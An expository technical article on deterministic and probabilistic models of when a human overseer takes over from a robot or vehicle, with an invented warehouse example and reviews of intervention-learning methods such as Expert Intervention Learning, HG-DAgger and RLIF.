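# Deterministic and probabilistic models of when a human overseer intervenes

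## What an intervention record shows and what a model adds

An overseer is a person who supervises a machine that acts on its own, such as a safety driver in an automated car, a technician watching a robot arm fit a peg into a hole, or a warehouse worker monitoring a self-driving cart. An intervention, or takeover, occurs when the overseer takes control of the machine or stops it. An emergency stop is the simplest intervention, because it halts the machine without showing it what to do instead.

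Robotics researchers use these takeovers as training data, partly because overseers intervene anyway and partly because spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the second argument for its method of training robots on the timing of interventions. A takeover doesn't record the overseer's reason, so a learning algorithm (the learner) needs some account of why people step in when they do. In deterministic models, the overseer intervenes exactly when the system's action is worse than some limit. In probabilistic models, the chance of an intervention rises gradually as the action gets worse, so the overseer sometimes lets a bad action pass or takes over when the action is tolerable.

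### States, actions and the log

Time runs in steps. At each step the system is in some state, which covers everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a cart, the state is its position, speed and load. The system chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and the state changes, perhaps partly by chance. Each step also brings a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going.

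An action can look harmless now and cost a great deal later, so the useful measure is the action value, the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s. In the standard definition, which Luo and colleagues also use,

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next, and E an average over everything that chance may do. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value also depends on who drives afterwards: a turn into a narrow aisle is worth more if the policy in charge of the following steps can steer.

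The learner often has only a log, with no rewards. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) record the state, the action the robot chose, the overseer's action (blank if the overseer did nothing) and the next state at every step. An emergency stop gives no overseer's action to record, so each row contains only the state, the robot's action and whether the overseer intervened.

### Why the log does not settle which actions were bad

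Suppose a row records that a cart at the end of aisle 4 turned left and the overseer did not intervene. The row doesn't show whether the turn was good, because the overseer may have found it clumsy but not worth walking across the floor to correct, or may have been looking at another cart. A row with an intervention is also ambiguous, because the overseer may have been responding to the action at that step, to one ten steps earlier, or to something other than the cart's actions.

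Korkmaz and Bıyık give a good example of how a lack of intervention can mislead a learner. A robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. If the jar is glass, the person watching will probably take control. If it is plastic, the person may well not intervene, because the worst outcome is less serious. The movement is equally careless in both cases, but a learner that treats a lack of intervention as approval would count it as good behaviour when the jar is plastic.

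Overseers also differ in patience. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes people of varying experience supervising a robot as it explored a space. Novices relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. One experienced participant reported giving the robot time to explore before intervening because it was navigating inefficiently. Two people with the same opinion of a robot can therefore produce quite different intervention logs.

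One response is to discard the rows where the human did not intervene. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that trained only on the stretches where the human was in control, and attributes the difficulty of using the rest to the fact that the human's criteria for intervening are not explicitly known. This approach can discard most of the data. In a pilot study in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised simulated robots for about 200,000 steps, of which only around 40,000 were intervention steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık object that the overseer's choice to leave the robot alone is itself evidence that its actions were good enough. That seems right, though it is not evidence that they were the best actions available.

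An intervention log can leave open how a policy should act, even when the overseer is perfectly attentive. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) simulates a lunar lander with an overseer who stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy can avoid every intervention by landing gently or by never going near the ground. The log rules out more policies when the overseer is stricter. If the overseer stops every departure from the best action, there is only one way to avoid intervention. An overseer who guards against a single disastrous action in a single state leaves many ways, including plenty that never finish the task.

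Better record-keeping would help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that each step in the log identify who acted, why control changed, and which later outcomes may count as evidence about the earlier decision. The logs used by Korkmaz and Bıyık and by Pronovost and colleagues have no field for why control changed, and someone who has just grabbed a steering wheel would struggle to record the reason.

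### What a model supplies

An intervention record doesn't include the overseer's reasons, so a model of the overseer substitutes assumptions for them. It assumes that the overseer judges some quantity, that there is a threshold for that quantity, and that the distance between the quantity and the threshold determines the probability of intervening.

Pronovost and colleagues write φ(s, a) for the chance that the overseer intervenes when the system takes action a in state s. With no further assumption, φ is a table of frequencies. From a long enough log, the learner could estimate that the overseer stops left turns into aisle 4 on 12 occasions in 100, but it would learn nothing about how good the turn is or about aisle 5. If φ is assumed to depend on the action only through its value, the figure of 12 in 100 becomes evidence about that value, and log entries from one aisle provide evidence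 about every other aisle where the values are comparable.

The assumption can be false. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of simulated overseer on a task in which a simulated hand rotates a pen. When the overseers intervened according to action values, the trained policies averaged about 78 on a scale where 100 matches a reference expert. When the overseers intervened at random, the average was about 35. So a policy can learn a good deal from interventions whose timing tracks value. But Luo and colleagues built that link into the simulated overseer, so the comparison doesn't show whether real people's timing tracks value as closely. They concede that their rule may not fully represent human behaviour, and they went on to test the method with a human operator.

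Published models differ in what they take the overseer to be judging:

- The action's own value. Spencer and colleagues assume that the overseer has a region of good-enough actions in mind and takes over as soon as the system leaves it, whatever the overseer would have done instead.
- The action's shortfall against the overseer's own action. Korkmaz and Bıyık compare the value of what the overseer would do with the value of what the overseer *expects* the robot to do, because in their setting the person must decide before seeing the robot's action.
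- The action's shortfall against a reference policy. The simulated overseer of Pronovost and colleagues steps in when an action's value falls too far below that of the optimal policy's action. Luo and colleagues mix the two kinds of shortfall. They compare the system's action with the overseer's, but score both with a separate reference value function, since a person may recognise bad driving without being able to drive well.
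- Recent progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues look at how much the value of the state has risen over the last several steps.

These four criteria can disagree about when to take over. If a cart is already wedged between two racks and the overseer could do no better, the action's value is low, which calls for a takeover, but its shortfall relative to the overseer's action is zero, which does not. In an empty hall, a sloppy turn may still have a high value but fall well short of what the overseer would have done, so only the shortfall calls for a takeover. A cart that repeatedly hesitates may lose very little at each step, so no single action has a large shortfall, even though the cart makes no progress over twenty steps.

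The shortfall is the most convenient of these quantities for comparing deterministic with probabilistic models, because both kinds already use it. There is usually a further unstated assumption that the threshold is the same everywhere. Pronovost and colleagues point out that a person may be quick to intervene where safety is at stake and much more relaxed elsewhere.

### Late, missed and spurious takeovers

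A late takeover is an intervention that comes some steps after the action that prompted it. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who slams on the brakes right before a collision. The mistake happened during the approach, perhaps several seconds earlier, but the log marks the moment of braking. A takeover can also be late on purpose, as when the experienced operator gave the robot time before stepping in.

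A takeover is missed when the action is past the threshold but the overseer does not intervene. For example, the overseer takes a phone call while the cart scrapes along a rack.

A spurious takeover is an intervention although the action was acceptable. The overseer's sleeve catches the stop button.

A missed takeover leaves a bad action logged as acceptable, and a spurious takeover logs an acceptable action as bad. A late takeover can cause both errors, because the action that warranted it is logged as acceptable and a later action, which may have been fine, is logged as bad. Pronovost and colleagues note that a spurious emergency stop also ends the episode, so the learner never sees the states that would have followed.

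### Notation

Write g for the shortfall, that is, how much worse the system's action is than the one the overseer would have taken, in units of value:

g = Q(s, overseer's action) − Q(s, system's action).

The threshold c is the shortfall at which the overseer is on the point of intervening. It includes the effort of intervening, so c is larger when the stop button is at the far end of the hall than when it is in the overseer's hand. Under the sharp-threshold rule, the overseer intervenes if and only if the shortfall g is greater than c.

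The noise scale s measures how gradually the chance of intervening rises around the threshold. In the logistic model, for instance, that chance is

1/(1 + exp(−(g − c)/s)),

which is one half when g equals c. As s goes to zero the curve steepens into the sharp rule. The letter s unfortunately has two jobs: inside Q(s, a) it is the state, and everywhere else it is the noise scale.

The miss rate m is the chance of no intervention when g is past c, regardless of the size of the shortfall. The false-alarm rate f is the chance of an intervention when the action is acceptable, regardless of its value. Adding these two rates to the sharp rule makes the chance of intervening 1 − m above the threshold and f below it. A large s produces most of its errors near the threshold, where the overseer is about as likely to intervene as not, whereas m and f stay the same at any distance from it. The miss rate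 is meant for distractions such as a phone call, which is as likely to coincide with a disaster as with a scrape.

Papers use the same symbols, especially β, to mean different things. Luo and colleagues use β for the probability that the overseer intervenes once the gap is too large, while Teegavarapu and colleagues use it for the probability that the overseer intervenes when progress is fine. Work on Boltzmann models, in which people choose options with probability proportional to exp(value/s), commonly uses β for the inverse temperature 1/s, which is not a probability and can exceed 1. A β of 0.95 therefore describes a dependable overseer in the first rule, an overseer who almost always interrupts good progress in the second, and a noise scale s of about 1.05 in a Boltzmann model.

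| Where | Symbol | Meaning there | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | δ | gap that the overseer lets pass | c |
| Luo and colleagues | β | chance of intervening above the gap; 1 − β below it | 1 − m, with f equal to m |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | α, β | chance of intervening when progress is too low (α) or adequate (β) | 1 − m and f, with low progress in place of g > c |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | c, σ | threshold; standard deviation of the normal curve | c and s |
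| Pronovost and colleagues | B | gap that the overseer lets pass | c |
| Spencer and colleagues | B | limit on the action's own cost | none, since g does not enter |
| Boltzmann models | β | inverse temperature | 1/s |

Spencer and colleagues also turn the scale upside down. Their Q is a cost, so a high number marks a bad action.

### A warehouse cart

An invented data set makes the models easier to compare, because we can check them against a known truth. In this one, an overseer watches a warehouse cart make five kinds of manoeuvre, A to E, 100 times each.

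| Manoeuvre | True shortfall g | Interventions in 100 | True chance of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0.047 |
| B | 1 | 12 | 0.119 |
| C | 2 | 27 | 0.269 |
| D | 4 | 73 | 0.731 |
| E | 5 | 88 | 0.881 |

The data follow a logistic model with c = 3 and s = 1, and the learner does not know this. For manoeuvre B, for example, (g − c)/s is −2, so the chance of intervention is 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.119. The counts are the true chances times 100, rounded to whole numbers. Real counts would vary around these values. For manoeuvre C, the standard deviation over 100 runs is between four and five interventions.

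The overseer intervenes 205 times in 500. With the threshold at 3, the sharp rule would have the overseer ignore every A, B and C and stop every D and E. The overseer departs from that rule 83 times, taking over during 44 acceptable manoeuvres and failing to take over during 39 unacceptable ones. By the definitions above, these are spurious and missed takeovers, yet m and f are both zero in the model that produced the data. All 83 come from the noise scale, as shown by their becoming less frequent with distance from the threshold: 27 each for C and D, 12 each for B and E, and 5 for A.

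The chance of intervening depends only on the ratio (g − c)/s. Shortfalls of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 10, with c = 6 and s = 2, would therefore have produced the same counts. A learner that had to infer the shortfalls along with c and s could not distinguish these values from the original ones, however long the log. It would need information from outside the log to fix the unit of value.

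## Fitting a sharp threshold

The sharp-threshold rule treats each action in an intervention log as good enough if the overseer allows it and not good enough if the overseer takes over. For example, if the overseer lets the cart turn left at the end of aisle 4, the rule counts that turn as good enough. It doesn't distinguish a barely tolerable turn from a perfect one, or account for errors such as missing a bad turn during a phone call or taking over by accident when a sleeve catches on the controls. But it lets the learner use the whole log, including the long stretches in which the overseer does nothing.

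*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) used an early rule of this kind to train a self-driving car. The overseer has a "permitted set" of safe states in mind, takes the wheel when the car leaves it, drives the car back into the set and returns control. The rule depends only on the state, and the car learns only from the recovery driving. The paper also fitted a threshold to the takeovers. It used several neural networks as the policy, treated disagreement among them as doubt, and set the threshold to the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers. Averaging over takeovers alone can overshoot the true threshold when many of them happen well past it. In the warehouse log, the mean shortfall over the 205 interventions is 3.9, although the true threshold is 3.

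Spencer and colleagues kept this model of the overseer and also used data from the periods when the human chose not to intervene. They describe their method, Expert Intervention Learning, as the first for learning from interventions to use those periods. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and reported most of the driving experiments. The 2021 version adds proofs and a test with an inconsistent expert.

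### Three kinds of constraint

The overseer has in mind a good-enough region, which is a set of state-action pairs. After taking over, the overseer steers the robot back into this region.

The learner uses a function with adjustable parameters θ to give each action a score, Q(s, a), and its policy picks the action with the lowest score. The threshold B is a cut-off on that score. Spencer and colleagues call the function Q, but it isn't an action value, because the log contains no rewards to link the score at one step to the score at the next.

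Each part of the log then supplies its own constraint:

- Where the robot acted and the overseer left it alone, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Where the robot's action led to a takeover, Q(s, a) > B. Spencer and colleagues include some of the steps leading up to the takeover.
- Where the overseer was in control, the overseer's action must cost strictly less than every other action available in that state.

An emergency stop supplies only the first two, because it includes no corrective action. Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 without loss of generality, since adding the same number to Q and B leaves every constraint unchanged.

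The first two constraints matter even when the overseer supplies corrections. Spencer and colleagues construct a counterexample in which a robot can go left or right at a junction. Going left leads to a second state, where the overseer always takes over and demonstrates the way out. A learner that trains only on the demonstration, as HG-DAgger does, can copy it perfectly and still turn left at the junction every time, so the overseer has to keep intervening. The constraint on bad actions penalizes the left turn, so the robot learns to go right.

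### From counting violations to a hinge loss

The obvious way to fit θ is to minimize the number of violations. The 0-1 objective is the number of good-enough rows with Q > B, plus the number of bad rows with Q ≤ B, plus a weight λ times the number of cases where the overseer's action does not cost less than an alternative. Before weighting, each violation counts as 1 regardless of its size.

Such a count is hard to minimise. A small change in θ usually leaves it unchanged, so the learner gets no hint about which way to move. Spencer and colleagues therefore replace each count with a hinge term, which is zero when the constraint holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation:

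- good-enough rows: max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- bad rows: max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- the overseer's actions: the sum over alternatives a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

If Q is linear in θ, as it was in their experiments, these terms are convex, so gradient descent on a fixed log can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

The log changes with θ, because a new θ means a new policy, which visits different states and provokes different interventions. Spencer and colleagues deal with this using an idea from DAgger, an older algorithm in which an expert labels every state the learner visits. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, and the learner adds the new log to the earlier ones and refits θ to all of them.

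Let ε be the average loss, over N rounds, of the single θ that would have done best in hindsight, and let γ_N be the regret, the amount by which the learner's average loss exceeds ε. The guarantee is that at least one of the N policies has an expected loss of at most ε + γ_N on the states it visits itself. This holds because the learner's average loss is ε + γ_N by definition, and the best policy can't be worse than the average. If the refitting method is "no-regret", meaning that γ_N goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, some policy ends up about as good as the best fixed θ.

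The same argument works with only the first two hinge terms, so Spencer and colleagues conclude that emergency stops alone are enough to learn a near-optimal policy. "Near-optimal" here means close to the lowest hinge loss that any available θ achieves. If no θ fits the overseer well, the guarantee can hold while the fit stays poor, however long learning continues.

### A useless solution with zero loss

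Unlike the count, the hinge terms have the flaw that a constant score minimizes them. Suppose Q equals B for every action in every state. The good-enough term is max(0, B − B) = 0, and the term for bad rows is also zero. The third term is zero too, because Q is the same for all actions. A score that is the same for a crash and a clean turn therefore achieves the lowest possible loss. With B = 0 and a linear Q, setting every weight to zero produces such a score.

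The original constraints exclude this constant-score solution because their inequalities are strict, so a bad action must score above B. The 0-1 objective is also strict and penalizes a constant score for every bad row and for every alternative to the overseer's action, but the hinge terms allow equality. Neither version of the method adds a margin, fixes the size of the weights or includes any other safeguard.

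Contradictory data make this worse. With B = 0 and a linear Q, halving all the weights halves the loss, so the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero, unless some informative set of weights fits the log perfectly. The theorem also guarantees much less, because ε is always zero, so a policy that chooses arbitrarily among its actions can satisfy it.

The robots in the experiments did learn, so training evidently did not end at this solution. Perhaps it started from non-zero weights and stopped before they shrank to zero, or it first reached a useful solution with little or no loss. Spencer and colleagues don't discuss this.

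The standard fix is to add a margin to the loss, making it max(0, 1 + Q − B) for good-enough rows and max(0, 1 + B − Q) for bad ones. A score of exactly B then gives a loss of 1 on every row, so the learner has to move scores to the correct side of B to reduce the loss.

### The warehouse log

A person who sometimes lets a manoeuvre pass and sometimes stops it produces constraints that contradict each other. For manoeuvre A in the warehouse log, 95 rows require Q ≤ B and 5 rows require Q > B. No score can satisfy both. Moving the threshold only changes how many rows are wrong:

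| Threshold c | Interventions the rule forbids | Non-interventions the rule forbids | Contradictions in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 0 | 295 | 295 |
| from 0 up to 1 | 5 | 200 | 205 |
| from 1 up to 2 | 17 | 112 | 129 |
| from 2 up to 4 | 44 | 39 | 83 |
| from 4 up to 5 | 117 | 12 | 129 |
| 5 or more | 205 | 0 | 205 |

The sharp rule produces at least 83 contradictions at any threshold, and exactly 83 at the true one. A more flexible score wouldn't lower this minimum, because the true threshold already puts every manoeuvre on the side that most of its rows support. Every threshold from 2 up to 4 gives this minimum, so the log only narrows c to that range.

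Comparing likelihoods doesn't help choose between thresholds here either. The sharp rule gives probability zero to an intervention on an acceptable action, and one such row makes the likelihood of the whole log zero. Every threshold in the table gives at least one row probability zero, so all the likelihoods are zero unless the model also allows for missed and spurious takeovers.

A hinge loss with a margin does produce an answer, but it discards most of what the counts contain. Write z for Q − B, and suppose the overseer intervened n times in 100 on some manoeuvre. For z between −1 and 1, the loss on those rows is

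n(1 − z) + (100 − n)(1 + z) = 100 + (100 − 2n)z.

The loss is 100 + 90z for manoeuvre A, 100 + 76z for B, and 100 + 46z for C. All three fall as z decreases and reach their minimum at z = −1. Below that, the good-enough rows add no loss while the loss from the intervention rows keeps growing, so the total rises again. For D and E the slope is negative, and the minimum is at z = 1.

| Manoeuvre | Interventions in 100 | Score z with the lowest loss | True (g − c)/s |
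|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 12 | −1 | −2 |
| C | 27 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 73 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 88 | 1 | 2 |

The learner identifies which side of the threshold each manoeuvre falls on, but not how far from it. If the cart can reach a shelf by either A or C, nothing makes its policy favour A, even though C provokes more than five times as many interventions. Without the margin, the result is worse, because the loss is lowest when all five manoeuvres score exactly B.

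This calculation lets each manoeuvre have its own score. If the learner instead knows the shortfalls and has to use a straight line, z = w(g − c), the best line has w = 1 and c = 3, which gives the true values in the last column. This match is a coincidence, because the slope depends only on the gap between C and D, the manoeuvres on either side of the threshold, and the margin makes z run from −1 to 1 across that gap. If the noise scale were half as large, the counts would be 0, 2, 12, 88 and 98, but the best line would be the same.

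Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that their method learns only a boundary. They argue that a robot that has to be optimal everywhere needs an expert's advice everywhere, whereas one that only has to avoid interventions can learn much faster. This trade-off works well when the overseer follows a sharp rule, since A and C would both be free of interventions. The warehouse overseer doesn't follow a sharp rule, so a cart that treats A and C as equals will be stopped more often than necessary.

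### The driving experiments

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to follow a rough path without hitting anything. At each step the car chose among 64 short planned movements. Its Q was a weighted sum of four features of the movement (leaving the permitted area, curvature, distance to the nearest obstacle and distance from the path) plus a constant. They trained the car separately on a straight hallway and a sharp right turn, in runs of 50 to 70 steps. Training started from deliberately bad weights and one full demonstration.

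In simulation, the overseer was a program with hand-tuned weights on the same features, and it took over whenever its score for the car's action passed a threshold. Expert Intervention Learning reached a lower error than HG-DAgger, DAgger and plain imitation of demonstrations, both for the same number of expert steps and for the same number of total steps. Spencer and colleagues also varied the threshold from −1 to 1, and an intermediate setting worked best after 200 steps. A strict overseer did most of the driving and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while a lax one gave it very little information.

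The results for the right turn, with a human expert and the physical car, are more mixed. The quality measures are for the policies after 24 runs of 70 steps.

| Method | Expert steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
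| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

In the physical tests, HG-DAgger stopped colliding after half as many total steps as Expert Intervention Learning, and with about 28 per cent fewer expert steps. By this measure, the tests don't corroborate the simulated advantage in sample efficiency, although Spencer and colleagues say they do. Expert Intervention Learning did drive much more smoothly, with about 38 per cent less jerkiness. This fits their explanation that HG-DAgger trains mostly on abrupt recoveries, while their method also learns from the smooth stretches where the expert didn't intervene.

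The human test also suited a sharp rule, because Spencer and colleagues trained their expert to intervene as consistently as possible, at about the same estimated danger wherever the car was. The experiment shows that the method works when someone follows the rule on purpose, but not how closely an untrained overseer would follow it.

### The test with an inconsistent expert

In the 2020 version, Spencer and colleagues left less consistent experts to future work and planned a user study. The 2021 version instead reports a simulated test on a racing game, in which the car steers left, right or straight using a simplified image of the track. The expert was a small neural network they had trained to play the game. Its scores determined both its actions and when it took over, and these scores often differed widely between similar-looking states.

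Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger initially needed fewer samples than DAgger, but both then plateaued. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to the expert's erratic scores, which labelled some bad states as good and vice versa. The solution training reached also depended heavily on the starting weights.

They suggest that a novice overseer might have a similar effect. The analogy is loose, because the simulated expert was erratic across similar states but always gave the same verdict on the same state and action, which the warehouse overseer would not. The learner also used the expert network's own internal features, so it could in principle have reproduced the expert's scores exactly. The test therefore involved a complicated sharp rule more than a noisy one, and even that capped performance.

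### Automated teachers

Later methods have moved away from fitting such constraints. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues give the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins and train it with ordinary reinforcement learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) points out that this removes the need to assume that the overseer's corrections are nearly optimal. Other methods let software decide when help is needed. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, contrasts human takeovers with requests from the robot, such as those made by ThriftyDAgger, which asks for help in unfamiliar states or when it estimates a low chance of finishing the task. *UniIntervene++* proposes a software agent that learns when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, with human takeover as a fallback.

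When the overseer is a program, the sharp rule can be exactly true because someone coded it that way. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated teacher that takes over from a student policy when the student's expected action value falls more than a fixed amount below the teacher's. In the warehouse notation, the teacher intervenes when g > c, with both action values calculated as if the teacher would drive from then on.

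The rule limits how much the pair can lose compared with the teacher driving alone. The loss is at most c at each step where the student keeps control, and zero where the teacher has control. Even if the student drives the whole way, the discounted total is at most c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a threshold of c = 0.5 allows a total loss of up to 50.

Xue and colleagues chose a value gap because a student can never outperform a teacher that intervenes whenever their actions differ. In their example, a cautious teacher follows a slow car and blocks every attempt to overtake. A teacher that compares values lets the student overtake if the expected return is high. They trained students on 100 driving-simulator scenes and tested them on 50 separate ones. Students trained under the value rule converged within 200,000 steps whether the teacher was good, mediocre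 or poor. Two earlier methods did much worse with the weaker teachers.

The practical version of such a teacher also takes over when several estimates of the value disagree, since that suggests an unfamiliar situation. Those takeovers follow an exact rule too, but they don't mean that g exceeded c. A learner that treats every takeover in the log as a sign that g exceeded c will label some acceptable actions unacceptable.

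Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, derive a threshold by comparing two losses. If the student acts in a given state, the loss is its shortfall g. If the expert acts instead, the student has a new action to imitate and may imitate it badly. Let e be the upper limit on the student's rate of imitation errors and Δ the largest loss one error can cause. The expected loss from putting the expert in control is then at most Δe, so the expert should take over when g is at least Δe.

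Δ is rarely known, so Liu and colleagues use a bound on the total loss over a task of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1. With threshold c, the loss is at most cH + δeH², where δ is the share of steps on which the expert takes over. The first term covers mistakes the expert lets pass, and the second covers imitation errors. Raising c increases the first term and reduces the second, so Liu and colleagues set them equal, which gives c = δeH. For a task of 100 steps, with e = 0.01 and the expert taking over on a tenth of the steps, c is 0.1 and the bound is 20. If the expert takes over on every step, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 100.

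The method re-estimates the threshold during training, and on the driving simulator the threshold fell as the student improved. The teacher therefore applies an exact threshold at each moment, but that threshold changes over the course of the log. Someone who fitted one value of c to the whole log would find decisions that contradict it, even though the teacher never made a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test with a human expert in the driving simulator. Their computed rule gave the best final performance. HG-DAgger, in which the person chose when to take over, did only slightly better than plain imitation of demonstrations and used more expert actions than the computed rule. Liu and colleagues conclude that people's timing is unreliable. Because the test had only one human expert, it is weak evidence about people in general, but it is a reason not to treat a person's takeovers as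 if a program had produced them.

### When a person's rule is sharp

A sharp rule is a reasonable model of a person when the threshold is clear and few actions fall near it. Written stop criteria can create these conditions. For example, if a warehouse tells its staff to stop any cart that crosses a painted line, the overseer judges the cart's position rather than its future rewards. The learner should then fit the threshold to position, since a cart can cross the line while doing something useful. If staff have to judge a distance by eye, they will still be inconsistent near the limit. How much this matters depends on the noise scale. In the logistic model, if every action lies at least five noise scales from the threshold, fewer than 7 rows in 1,000 will contradict the sharp rule.

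The overseer also needs enough time. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the expert can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

A sharp threshold also fits clear catastrophes well. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked human overseers to block only actions they considered "unacceptable under any circumstances". The overseer lets a car drive slowly while it learns, because that is merely inefficient, but must stop it from hitting a pedestrian, even on its first day.

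Saunders and colleagues tried this on three Atari games, with two of the researchers as overseers. The catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player could avert at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. They also slowed the games down. A human watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training, and then a neural network trained on the human's decisions took over the blocking.

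Without oversight, the game-playing programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The rule was as clear in Road Runner as in the other games, since a life is either lost or not. But the many situations that lead to a death were difficult to recognise, and the game-playing program found some that the network misjudged.

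Saunders and colleagues trained the network with a smooth loss to output a number between 0 and 1 for each action, and chose a sharp cut-off for blocking only after training. They set the cut-off low, accepting that the network would block some harmless actions, because missing a catastrophe was the worse mistake.

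## Deriving the probit, logistic and Boltzmann models

The warehouse overseer stopped manoeuvre C 27 times in 100, although its shortfall was 2 every time. A sharp threshold alone can't produce that mixture, but a sharp threshold with a random error can. Suppose the overseer intervenes when

g + e > c,

where g is the shortfall, c is the threshold and e is an error that takes a new value at each decision. Choosing a distribution for e turns this rule into a probability. Normal errors give the probit model, and logistic errors give the logistic model. The Boltzmann model needs a separate error for each thing the overseer could do, and with only two options it is identical to the logistic model.

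### From the error to the chance of intervening

The overseer intervenes when e is greater than c − g. For manoeuvre C, with a threshold of 3, that means an error above 1. If the errors are symmetric around zero, as many of them lie above c − g as lie below g − c, so

chance of intervening = F(g − c),

where F(x) is the share of errors below x.

If the errors are normal with standard deviation s, the chance is Φ((g − c)/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. This is the probit model. If the errors instead follow a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the chance is 1/(1 + exp(−(g − c)/s)). In this logistic model, s is the standard deviation of the errors divided by about 1.81.

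McFadden's (1976) survey of statistical models of choice, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, allows F to be any cumulative distribution, not just these two. With uniform errors, the chance of intervention rises linearly with the shortfall up to some point, beyond which the overseer always intervenes. With Cauchy errors, which are occasionally enormous, the chance of a missed takeover falls very slowly as the action gets worse.

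An early version of the probit argument comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927. People who compare the same two handwriting samples on different occasions don't always prefer the same one. Thurstone's explanation was that the perceived quality of each sample fluctuates. An overseer's estimates of two actions could fluctuate in the same way. If the estimate for the overseer's own action has standard deviation σ₁, the estimate for the system's action has standard deviation σ₂, and the two have correlation r, then

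s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

The correlation between the errors can matter as much as their size. Thurstone describes a judge in a generous mood who rates both samples higher than usual, so much of the error cancels when the judge compares them. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, s is 1.41 if r is 0 and 0.45 if r is 0.9. An overseer who is too optimistic about the whole route can therefore misjudge both actions badly and still intervene consistently.

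Thurstone defined his scale of quality by spacing the samples so that the fluctuations would be normal, so he did not have to assume that they were. A learner's scale can't be adjusted in this way, because an action value is a sum of rewards, and if we stretched part of the scale, the values would no longer be sums of rewards. To treat an overseer's errors as normal, we therefore have to assume that they are.

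### What the error stands for

The overseer may misjudge the action, seeing a shortfall of 2 as 3.2. The threshold c may also vary. If a bad morning lowers it from 3 to 1.8, the overseer takes over during manoeuvre C despite seeing it accurately. Or the overseer may be consistent but know something missing from the log, such as that a colleague is kneeling behind the rack.

*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes a similar difference between disciplines. In the psychological interpretation, choice is itself probabilistic. McFadden, an economist, treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst doesn't know about the person and the options.

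All these explanations lead to the same formula for a single decision, but they give different predictions when decisions follow each other closely. Suppose the cart does something like manoeuvre B for ten steps in a row, with a 0.119 chance of an intervention at each. If the error is new at every step, the chance of at least one intervention is 1 − 0.881¹⁰, or 72 per cent. If the error comes from something that stays the same for all ten steps, like the colleague behind the rack, the chance remains 12 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the rows together, as the usual likelihood does, assumes that the error is new at every step.

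### A separate error for each option

Taking over often involves choosing what to do next. The overseer might leave the cart alone, stop it, reverse it or steer it around the rack. Let option i have value vᵢ and its own error eᵢ, and suppose the overseer picks the option with the largest vᵢ + eᵢ. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x/s)), the chance of choosing option i is

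exp(vᵢ/s) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/s).

The Boltzmann model can be derived by a change of variable. Let Tᵢ = exp(−(vᵢ + eᵢ)/s). The overseer chooses the option with the largest vᵢ + eᵢ, which is the one with the smallest Tᵢ. When eᵢ follows the Gumbel distribution, the probability that Tᵢ exceeds t is exp(−t·exp(vᵢ/s)). This is also the probability of waiting longer than t for an event that occurs at a constant rate of exp(vᵢ/s), so the overseer's choice corresponds to whichever event occurs first. The probability that event i occurs first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, or exp(vᵢ/s)/Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/s), which is the Boltzmann model.

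When the only options are to intervene or not, the overseer compares Q(s, overseer's action) − c with Q(s, system's action). The difference is g − c, so the Boltzmann formula reduces to the logistic model, 1/(1 + exp(−(g − c)/s)).

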